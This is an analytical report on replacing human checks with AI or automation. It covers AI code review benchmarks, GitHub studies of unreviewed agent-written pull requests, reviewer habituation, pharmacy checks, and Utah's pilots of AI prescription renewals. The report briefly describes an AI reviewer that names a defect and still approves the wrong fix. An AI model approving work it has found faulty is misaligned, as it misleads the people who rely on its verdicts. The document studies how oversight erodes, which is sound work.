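Whether replacing human reviewers does harm depends on how good the replacement is. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were found only after it. The AI reviewers were not told that the pull requests contained bugs.

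The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. The Opus 5 reviewer took about ten minutes and cost about $3 per review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the AI reviewers that replaced people did their reviews in April 2026 or earlier, so they probably found fewer bugs than today's best reviewers do.

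The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught, but only 64.2% of those that people had missed. It is therefore most effective on bugs that a human reviewer would have caught anyway, as in the earlier calculation with dependent checks, although 64.2% is still a high catch rate for a second check.

| Reviewers | Bugs caught, per 100 in the test | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 50 | 50 |
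| Best AI alone | 72 | 28 |
| Both | 82 | 18 |

As in the earlier example of a human check behind a good AI tool, replacing people with the AI lowers the number of missed bugs, but keeping both lowers it further. How much further depends on the share of bugs that people catch, which was half in this test because Yang and colleagues chose half the bugs from those that people had caught. The AI missed about a fifth of the bugs that people caught, and human review adds only that fifth. If people caught only 20 of every 100 bugs, keeping them alongside the AI would catch about four more. If they caught almost none, as one might suspect of a reviewer who approves a long change within a minute, dropping their review would let through almost no additional bugs.

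This is a strong case for letting AI take over routine approvals, but it is weaker for companies' private code. Yang and colleagues ran the same test on 800 pull requests from two large private code bases, and bug detection was up to 25.5% lower. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the product, or how the program behaved when it ran.

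AI reviewers also did worse on longer changes and on bug fixes. Their odds of catching a new bug were about half as high in a bug fix as in a new feature of similar size. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests were getting longer and bug fixes were growing faster than features, so more of the work was becoming the kind that AI reviews least well. AI was better than people at catching severe bugs, but people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, which none of the company's quality measures would have picked up.

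When the AI reviewers failed, they had usually looked in the right place. The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 96% of reviews, commented on that file in 80%, and identified the bug in 56%. They ran the code in only about 8% of their steps. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was supposed to do. This problem could be bigger when an AI writes the code, the comment and the description, since a misunderstanding would then appear in all three. The test cannot measure how often that happens, because many of its bugs, which go back to 2015, predate AI-written code.

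The test also leaves out false alarms, which take up people's time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and saved no time. The combined human and AI figure of 82 may therefore be too high for real teams, because it holds only if people read as carefully with an AI review as they did without one.

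An AI reviewer can find a bug in a fix and still approve it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), AI reviewers judged proposed fixes, some of them plausible but wrong. At one setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong fixes, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect in its comments. A person who read the comments could have caught those 16, but a system that merges whatever the AI approves would have merged them.

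## Public code repositories as evidence on skipped review

The company records that He and colleagues studied cannot show how people review code elsewhere. Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to read and reuse, leave a much larger record. Many keep it on GitHub, a website that shows who proposed each change, who commented on it and whether it was merged. Researchers have used these records to estimate how often people merge AI-written changes without review. The estimates range from about one in eight to about four in five, largely because the researchers define review differently.

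### What GitHub records

A GitHub repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes. For every pull request, researchers can download the changed lines, the general discussion, the comments on particular lines and any formal verdict, in which a reviewer approves the change, asks for revisions or only comments. They also need to know which pull requests came from a coding agent, an AI tool that edits the code and opens the pull request itself. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists the usual clues: accounts that belong to an agent, labels that its platform adds, and information saved with the code. An agent's pull request that has none of these clues looks like a person's work.

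*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the collection that most of these studies use, which holds 932,791 pull requests opened by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) up to 1 August 2025. Comments and reviews are available for only 33,596 of them, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. The star cutoff greatly affects how many pull requests are included. An earlier version of the collection, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), required 500 stars and kept only 7,122 pull requests.

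Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the smaller part, so a study that pools the five agents mostly describes how people handled Codex in mid-2025. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests but 51.2% of Copilot's.

Researchers also need human-written pull requests from the same repositories and months, because projects differ in their habits. Even then, the comparison can be uneven. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), the records of human-written pull requests were collected in June 2026, so those pull requests had up to eleven months longer to reach a decision than agent-written ones opened on the same day.

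### Two counts from the same collection

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, counted merged pull requests that had no comment or review from any person except the one who opened them. The share was 79.0% for changes that people wrote with an agent and 19.8% for changes they wrote without one. Gao and colleagues also grouped authors by how much of the project's existing code they had written. Their counts give these shares of merged changes without outside human feedback:

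| Author's standing in the project | Written with AI | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of existing contributors | 60.7% | 14.7% |
| Bottom half of existing contributors | 57.5% | 23.0% |
| Newcomer, with none of the existing code | 86.8% | 23.0% |

Newcomers who used AI got the least scrutiny. Their merged changes drew an average of 0.18 comments and took about four hours to merge, compared with 2.99 comments and nearly four days for newcomers who worked without AI. Maintainers worried about errors should give newcomers' AI-assisted changes the most scrutiny, since newcomers know the code least.

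However, some of these newcomers may not have been new. Gao and colleagues did not match different usernames belonging to the same person, and a merge within hours, without comments from anyone else, is what one would expect from contributors who can merge their own work. The researchers also suspect that people gave the agents easy tasks, which would need less review.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.38% of the agent-written pull requests in AIDev. Their figure is close to Gao and colleagues', but the two teams measured different things. Duma and colleagues included pull requests that never merged, and they counted comments from AI reviewers as reviews. Without the AI reviewers, the share with no review rises to 84%. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of later repairs to agents' work, nonetheless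 cites the 61% as the share without human review.

The result reversed when Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same repositories. There, 28.92% of the agent-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 34.52% of the human-written ones. In the other repositories, 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. The high overall figure therefore comes mainly from repositories where the study had no human-written changes to compare, so it cannot show whether people there treated AI-written code differently.

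| Recorded review, within the same repositories | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of both agent-written and human-written pull requests. Review by people alone was less common for agent-written pull requests, making up 8.08% of those reviewed, compared with 25.21% of the reviewed human-written ones. When an AI reviewer commented first, the person who followed was no longer an independent check.

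About 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the whole change or only the error message. The other comments don't all show careful reading either, because Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) in the same category as detailed criticism.

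The two studies report very different review rates even for human-written code. Gao and colleagues found outside human feedback on 80% of merged changes, while Duma and colleagues found people taking part in only 31% of pull requests. One reason is that Duma and colleagues treated pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had silently approved them. They also analyzed 39,122 comments, which matches AIDev's count of general discussion comments. That count excludes formal verdicts and comments on particular lines. If they used only general discussion comments, they missed much of the ordinary review of both human-written and AI-written code.

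A pull request with comments only from AI reviewers may still have had a human reader. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) give this warning in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, whose data cover only the AI side of the review. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests from AIDev and found none that AI reviewers had formally approved on their own. Among those without a formal verdict, 45.2% were merged when only AI had commented and 68.4% when only people had. So some of the pull requests that seem to lack human review were never merged.

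### The person who ran the agent

An agent's pull request may come from the agent's account or from the account of the person who ran it. When it came from the person's account, Gao and colleagues ignored that person's comments, since authors can't review their own work, but the same comments would count as outside feedback if the agent's account had opened it. Among merged pull requests, 79% of those from people's accounts had no human feedback, compared with only 1.7% of those from agents' accounts. The share for both groups combined is 64%.

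Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) show in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that this choice can reverse a finding. From a different collection, they sampled 3,000 repositories where both agents and people had opened pull requests. They could retrieve 2,860 of these, with more than 2.5 million pull requests up to February 2026. The table shows who discussed merged changes, averaged across projects.

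| People in the discussion | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is considered the author, the person who ran it can count as a reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written changes had a reviewer other than the author, compared with 48.0% of human-written changes. If the agent is considered merely a tool, the person who ran it is the author, and only 25.4% of agent-written changes had another reviewer.

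The lower figure is the better measure of a lost check. Someone who reads their own agent's code may still catch its mistakes, but this is equivalent to a programmer rereading their own work, not to a colleague's review. If that person asked for the wrong thing, the code can match the request and still be wrong, and a colleague would be more likely to notice.

### Review that came back

People can resume a check after skipping it. In mid-2025, according to Agarwal and colleagues, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written pull requests. The share of repositories that merged every agent-written change without review fell from 34% to 13%. The median time to merge also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026.

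Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as an early willingness to merge agents' work unchecked, followed by a return to normal practice. It is encouraging that no manager had to order that return. But the projects using agents in early 2026 may not be the same ones that used them in May 2025. If careful projects adopted agents later, the average would improve even if no project changed its habits.

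The measure also overstates the recovery because it counts comments from the person who ran the agent as human review. Review by anyone else grew only modestly. Many projects may have gone from no recorded check to one by the agent's user, which is still one fewer than in the traditional chain.

In the median project, almost no changes went unreviewed in any month, whether an agent or a person wrote them. The high early rate came from a minority of projects, some of which merged many changes. This is also why the 12% is much lower than the 34.5% in the table, which covers the whole period and weights small and large projects equally.

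### Which changes go in without review

Agarwal and colleagues also compared types of change, which gives the most direct evidence in these data on what people skip first. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agent-written test changes had no review, compared with 41% of refactoring changes (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The unreviewed share of human-written changes varied much less, from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to the systems that build and test the code.

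Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems. If so, people are limiting review to the cases where they think it matters, which is consistent with weighing risks sensibly. A bug fix, for example, would seem riskier than a new test because it changes how the product behaves.

The pattern has other possible explanations. The figures leave out projects that review everything, and they don't separate the effect of the type of change from the effects of the agent, the project or the month. If a few lightly reviewed projects used agents mainly to write tests, a large share of tests would go unreviewed even if nobody had judged them safer.

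Skipping review of automated tests is also riskier than it looks, because it weakens a later check on the code, though no user notices at the time. A badly written test can let errors through for years. If an agent misunderstands a task and writes both the code and its test, the test may contain the same mistake and pass.

The shares also don't show where most unreviewed changes are. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that bug fixes make up 24% of agent-written pull requests in AIDev, and tests and refactoring together no more than 15%. If the rates that Agarwal and colleagues found applied to AIDev, people would merge nearly as many bug fixes without review as tests and refactorings combined.

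### Habituation or justified trust

People may keep reviewing every change but read each one less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in AIDev, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. It divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

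Splitting each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers stop looking closely after many harmless changes, much as the engineers Vaughan studied stopped treating damaged seals as a warning. Alternatively, the reviewers' trust may have been justified. If the agents' code improved, or developers learned which jobs to give the agents, reviewers were right to approve more of the code. Lijo's calculation also implies that a reviewer should spend less time checking when errors become rarer.

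Several findings count against the simplest version of justified trust. Approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and the calendar date made little difference once Yu and colleagues controlled for that number. The pull requests did not get smaller. Approvals of human-written changes in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

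None of these findings rules out justified trust, though. A developer who has reviewed 50 changes from an agent has probably also learned to give it clearer instructions and more suitable work. The agent's code would then improve as the developer gained experience, regardless of the date. The falling approval rate for human-written code fits either explanation.

Yu and colleagues rely most on the number of comments. Reviewers who became clearly more approving wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate stayed stable wrote about as many as before. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers were just as attentive, because they would find less to criticize.

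Workload may explain part of the change. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in a reviewer's earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. GitHub does not record how much of that time a person spent reading. The delay most likely came from a growing queue, as at the company that He and colleagues studied.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by two members of the team and a new colleague, examined the comments in the same reviews. It again found more approvals, as expected with the same data, but the 10,104 comments did not become less substantial. Their average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. They remained about as varied and as specific about the code, and they suggested actions about as often.

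Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were no vaguer. This weakens the case for habituation without refuting it, since a tired reviewer could skim most changes and still write specific comments on the few that looked wrong. In the follow-up, changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so a manager who waited for comments to deteriorate would get no early warning.

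The code's later history is better evidence, though still indirect. Kraishan counted changes that someone appeared to reverse within 90 days of merging.

| Author | Apparently reversed within 90 days |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Codex's code had the least recorded review and the fewest reversals, as one would expect if people had good reason to trust it. But Codex may also have received easier work, and people who don't read code are less likely to notice that it needs reversing. Kraishan's method can count the reversal of another change to the same file as a reversal of the agent's work, so the absolute rates are uncertain.

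Approvals rose most for Copilot, by 9.1 percentage points, and its reversal rate was not clearly different from the human rate. Reviewers may have distrusted Copilot more than a human colleague at first and then corrected that. By June 2025, however, reviewers were approving agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than human-written ones, and the reversal rates for most agents don't justify that preference.

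Other measures of quality are mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites one study in which people changed agent-written code less often than human-written code, but more often to fix a fault. In another, 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems that automatic analysis found were still in the latest version of the code.

On this evidence, people approve more and comment less as they gain experience with agents, but nobody has shown that they catch a smaller share of errors. AIDev does not record the errors that reviewers missed. Yu and colleagues suggest auditing long runs of approvals by the same person, which would help provide that data.

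### Reviews and projects that leave no trace

In comment counts, a change that a maintainer read without commenting looks the same as one that nobody read. This problem will probably grow as review moves out of pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed. Developers use it to examine and revise code in a conversation with an agent, and the change can go into the project without a pull request. Zed no longer uses pull requests for Delta's own code, to which 33 people had contributed 570 changes by mid-September 2026.

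If a team reviews a change in conversation and then opens a pull request as a formality, researchers will see a merge with no recorded review. Treude and Baltes point out that the rise in unreviewed merges reported by Faros AI could therefore continue even if people reviewed every change.

Other projects have shut out some or all outside contributors. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. The web browser Ladybird takes code only from its maintainers, and the project behind Codex accepts no outside code. GitHub now lets any project turn off pull requests. Projects that do so disappear from later samples, while those that only restrict pull requests remain in the samples with fewer changes from outsiders.

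This could bias the results in either direction. Review will look rarer than it is if the most careful projects close to outside contributions, and healthier than it is if the projects that close are those whose reviewers could no longer cope. Researchers will struggle to tell which has happened, because GitHub shows a project's current setting but not the date it changed.

These restrictions can also protect human review. A maintainer who reads 20 changes from trusted colleagues may catch more errors than one who skims 200 from strangers, but someone who counted only human reviews would record a decline.

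### Newer agents and newer records

Most of these data come from agents that ran on 2025 models. According to Treude and Baltes, GitHub reported more than 17 million agent-written pull requests a month in June 2026. At that rate, the whole AIDev collection equals less than two days of pull requests. The agents now in use are far more capable, so the old reversal rates are weak evidence of how much trust today's agents deserve. How people behave when they have too much to review may have changed less.

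*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides newer figures, up to June 2026, from open-source projects run by AI developers and other large organizations. It compares recent quarters with early 2024, before coding agents were common. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged changes with no detectable AI use, the same as before. For changes with detectable AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when every contributor had equal weight, so it seems to come from a few people who submit many AI-written changes.

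Comments per line of code fell much more than reviews did. By June 2026, AI-written changes received 36% as many comments per thousand lines as changes had in early 2024, and other changes received 46% as many. Some of this drop is due to longer changes, because a reviewer who leaves one comment on every change will show half the rate when changes double in length. The median regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code as in early 2024. Reviewers may have written as many comments as before, or more, but the number of comments didn't grow as fast as the amount of code.

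Review was rarest for the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automated tools. People reviewed about half of the changes from such accounts in early 2024, but the rate later fell below 30%. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the decline came from changes in which projects were sampled. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume, whether or not they showed signs of AI use.

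## Pharmacy rules and error studies

Pharmacies were handing checks to technicians, barcode scanners and robots decades before they had AI. Direct evidence on AI is still limited to a few tests of software on hospital orders, the mock-vial trial by Lester and colleagues, and pilots in Utah whose results so far come mostly from the companies running them. The older changes are informative because each usually affected a single check, and researchers often counted the errors that got past it.

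### Technicians checking technicians

Technicians fill most doses in American hospitals, and a pharmacist traditionally inspects them before they leave the pharmacy. In *How many hospital pharmacy medication dispensing errors go undetected?* (2006), Cina, Gandhi and colleagues inspected 140,755 doses at one large hospital and found errors in 5,075 of them (3.6%). Pharmacists caught 4,016 of those errors (79%) in their routine check. They missed the other 1,059, so about one dose in 133 left the pharmacy with an error. Roughly a quarter of the missed errors could have harmed a patient.

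Many hospitals now let a second, specially trained technician do this check, which is called tech-check-tech. A person still looks at every dose, so this is not one of the five losses, but it was an early sign of which check pharmacists were most willing to give up. At two California hospitals, Ambrose, Saya and colleagues (2002) found that technicians checked trays of single doses with 99.88% accuracy, compared with 99.52% for pharmacists. Across 11 studies, Adams, Martin and Stolpe (2011), in *Tech-check-tech*, found average accuracy of 99.6% for technicians and 99.3% for pharmacists. *Documenting the evolution of the relationship between the pharmacy support workforce*, which covers technicians' roles in several countries, reports comparable accuracy but describes many studies of these expanded roles as exploratory.

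Accuracy rates like these make a check look better than it is, because most doses are right before anyone checks them. At the hospital that Cina and colleagues studied, a checker who approved every dose without looking would have been 96.4% accurate. At the same error rate, 99.3% accuracy would mean catching about 81% of the errors, and 99.6% would mean catching about 89%. The technicians in these studies had also passed special training and knew someone was auditing their work, so an ordinary technician on a busy shift might do worse.

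Since 2007, California has allowed hospital pharmacy technicians to check ward stock and single doses. They may do so only after a pharmacist has reviewed the patient's order, and only in hospitals whose pharmacists also provide clinical care on the wards.

### Barcodes and robots

A barcode scan checks that a drug matches the one on the order. Poon, Cina and colleagues (2006) counted errors before and after a hospital pharmacy introduced scanning. In the two arrangements where staff had to scan every dose, the errors that scanning was designed to prevent fell by 93% to 96%. In a third arrangement, where staff did not have to scan every dose, errors fell by 60%, but those that could have harmed a patient became 2.4 times as common.

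Robots go further by picking and packaging the drug themselves. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) announced in 2011 that its new robotic pharmacy had prepared 350,000 doses without an error during its introduction. If the hospital would have noticed any error, the true error rate was probably below one in 115,000, far better than one in 133. An error here means a package that does not match the order, so accurately filling a dangerous order does not count as one.

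A technician who loads the wrong drug into a robot may affect hundreds of patients, while one who takes the wrong bottle from a shelf usually fills one prescription wrongly. It therefore makes sense to move the human check from the finished package to the stock that goes into the machine.

Texas's rules for community pharmacies let an automated device perform the final check if it confirms that the right drug and strength carry the right label for the right patient. No pharmacist has to inspect the finished bottle if a pharmacist has checked the prepackaged stock and the accuracy of each new prescription. Pharmacies that fill prescriptions in bulk benefit most, because inspecting thousands of correct bottles a day takes a lot of a pharmacist's time.

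Neither state gave up the human product check unconditionally. California and Texas both require a pharmacist to check the order itself.

### Orders that no pharmacist reviews

Order verification has been harder to delegate. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, expects a pharmacist to review each order before the hospital releases the drug, with the exceptions mentioned earlier. Small hospitals without a night pharmacist have long released some drugs overnight and reviewed the orders in the morning.

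In autoverification, the hospital's records system releases an order immediately if it meets conditions the hospital has set. Typical candidates are saline for flushing a drip, contrast agents for scans, and common emergency-department drugs at ordinary doses. An order that triggers an allergy, dose or interaction alert goes to a pharmacist. In this report's terms, the hospital has limited the pharmacist's check to some cases.

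For a saline flush, the pharmacist's review adds almost nothing. The argument for skipping review is weaker for a painkiller, because the allergy alert works only if someone has recorded the allergy. Published evaluations tend to come from single hospitals and measure speed more often than harm, so they don't show how many errors a pharmacist would have caught. An organization could find out by having pharmacists review a random sample of orders the system has released.

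In *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995) traced preventable drug injuries at two Boston hospitals to the step where the mistake began. Ordering accounted for 56%, and dispensing, the step that product verification checks, accounted for 4%.

Dispensing errors caused few injuries partly because pharmacists were inspecting the doses. Based on the numbers from Cina and colleagues, almost five times as many errors would have got through without that inspection or a replacement for it. If injuries had risen in proportion, dispensing would have caused about 19 injuries for every 56 caused by ordering. Ordering errors, which barcodes cannot detect, would still have done more harm.

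### The nurse's second signature

The best evidence that some checks add little comes from an Australian children's hospital, where Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them. The second nurse almost always took part, but only 36 of the checks were independent.

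Double-checking was not clearly associated with fewer errors for these doses. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Patients might well be safer if a ward used those hours for something else.

The study provides little evidence about properly independent double checks, because there were almost none to observe. It also had few doses for comparison, since nurses skipped the required double check only about 230 times, and the confidence interval does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. When nurses double-checked a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Nurses may have been more attentive when they had chosen to ask for help. They may also have asked more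 often on quieter shifts, when errors were less likely anyway.

Bar-code scanning at the bedside has a better record. In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), Poon, Keohane and colleagues compared hospital units with and without it. Errors unrelated to timing affected 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it. On this evidence, a hospital that replaced a routine second signature with a scanner would probably have fewer errors.

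But scanning can become a formality too. *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround in American hospitals. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes and scanned those instead of the wristbands, so the log recorded identity checks that nobody had made.

### Thirty-eight tablets instead of one

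A 2013 overdose at UCSF's children's hospital shows how one wrong order can pass a series of checks. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed it in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The patient was a 16-year-old boy who normally took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day.

1. He weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to order by weight for children under 40 kg. A doctor in training ordered 5 mg per kilogram, or 193 mg. The nearest tablet contained 160 mg.
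2. Rounding had changed the dose by more than 5%, so a safety rule required the pharmacist to ask for a new order. He asked the doctor to reorder 160 mg.
3. The doctor typed 160, but the screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The order came to more than 6,000 mg, or 38½ tablets. An overdose alert appeared and she dismissed it.
4. The pharmacist also dismissed an alert and approved the order.
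5. The pharmacy robot packaged 38½ tablets, exactly as ordered.
6. The nurse, who was working away from her usual unit, thought the number strange. She scanned the tablets, and the system confirmed that they matched the order.
7. The boy, who was used to taking unusual medicines, swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure. He survived.

Two of these steps gave staff a real chance to question the dose, but frequent alerts had made both less effective. Wachter reports that the hospital's pharmacists saw alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 orders in one month.

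The robot and the barcode scanner both worked as designed. They compared the tablets with the order, so they could not detect a wrong order, however accurate they were. A second scanner would not have helped. The scan may even have done harm at the bedside, where the nurse correctly suspected a problem but trusted the scan result instead.

The robot had also removed what Cohen and colleagues call a passive control. A technician who had to collect 38 tablets for one dose would very likely have stopped to ask why. An accuracy test of the robot would not have detected this loss. The overdose shows that product verification was sometimes catching wrong orders, although that was not its official purpose. A single overdose does not show that robots make hospitals less safe overall, since they prevent many packaging mistakes that people used to make.

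### Software that sorts orders

Some hospitals now use software to point pharmacists to the orders most likely to be wrong. At a Chinese hospital described in *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, the system puts a colored light beside each prescription for an intravenous drug. Blue means the prescription is correct, red means a pharmacist should review it, and black warns that the drug may be unsafe for the patient. The system is rule-based and depends on the hospital keeping its rule database up to date.

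Machine learning can look for unusual orders that no rule describes. Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues (2020) tested such a system on 3,364 orders at a Paris hospital. It flagged 74% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention, and 74% of its flags were right. This could be valuable as a check on top of full review. But if pharmacists read only the flagged orders, 26 of every 100 problem orders would reach patients without a pharmacist seeing them. Today's models would probably do better, but a hospital would need to measure what share of problem orders its model misses before letting pharmacists skip the unflagged orders.

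The change from one use to the other could happen without anyone deciding to make it, if a pharmacist with a long queue read the red and black prescriptions carefully and approved the blue ones at a glance.

### Utah withdraws the physician in stages

Utah is testing the removal of an earlier check, the physician's decision to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that temporarily waive particular state rules. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for patients who already take a medicine on an approved list. The list originally had 192 drugs, including blood thinners and heart medicines, and excludes controlled substances.

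Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how an AI system handles prescription renewals. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle, and the system looks up the latest prescription in a national database. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests. It can approve the renewal or pass the case to a physician. Human review decreases as the number of patients grows. Other companies have similar terms.

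| Company and task | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health, renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly sample |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

The terms for Nolla come from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that physicians do the second-stage reviews daily and that the pilot ends in October 2027. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes different terms for pilots of this kind. Two physicians approve each prescription at first, reviews are weekly in the second stage, and the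 third stage uses a monthly sample of at least 10%.

To advance, a company must do more than reach the required number. According to the same document, a pilot like Nolla's can move to its second stage only if AI and physicians agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed none of the conditions that require it to stop. Legion Health has to reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage and 99% in its second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A severe adverse event in a pilot like Nolla's brings back full human review. Few of the organizations in earlier sections set such conditions before reducing a check.

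These review samples are small for detecting rare harm, though. If physicians review 100 prescriptions and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. It could be as high as 1.2% after 250 clean reviews, and 0.24% after 1,250. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels for adults with milder acne, so most mistakes would be reversible, but a 1.2% rate of dangerous errors would be unacceptable for a blood thinner.

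Another weakness of Doctronic's original threshold was that 250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs would have meant about 1.3 reviews per drug, and in practice common drugs would have taken up most of the reviews. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group advances. If the groups match the nine classes in the original list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before they are issued, instead of 250. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

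Sampling is a weak check when problems are rare. Suppose a service issues 2,000 renewals a month and one in 200 is unsafe. A 5% sample would miss all ten unsafe renewals in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would miss them all in more than a third. Sampling can reveal a large rise in unsafe renewals, but it will not protect most affected patients.

### Early results from the renewals

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases where its physicians disagreed with the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Physicians were still reviewing every refill in July, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), so the early safety record reflects AI use with full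 physician review.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports, from data that journalists obtained, that Doctronic had received 2,317 requests by the end of September and the AI had completed fewer than 600. Slides for the state's medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, describe the system as generally overcautious. This caution is reassuring for safety, but it means the service may save less work than the number of requests suggests.

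Doctronic reports that its AI agrees with physicians 97% of the time. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If they had reviewed 600 renewals, that would be about one in 46. Some of the 13 may have been matters of judgment, and according to the state's slides, physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair standard for a routine decision, but it would hide a problem if physicians' disagreements with each other were mostly trivial and the AI's mistakes were more dangerous.

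High agreement also doesn't show that the AI and the reviewer had the information they needed. Some drugs on the list require regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and who warn that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The AI can ask whether a patient had a test, but a patient who says yes may not know that the result was abnormal. If the reviewing physician reads only the same conversation, the physician and the AI could both approve the renewal, and this would count as agreement.

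The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in an April letter. Eleven of its 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, said he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. A doctor can notice such changes when renewing a prescription, so replacing that renewal with an online form may remove a check that was never written down.

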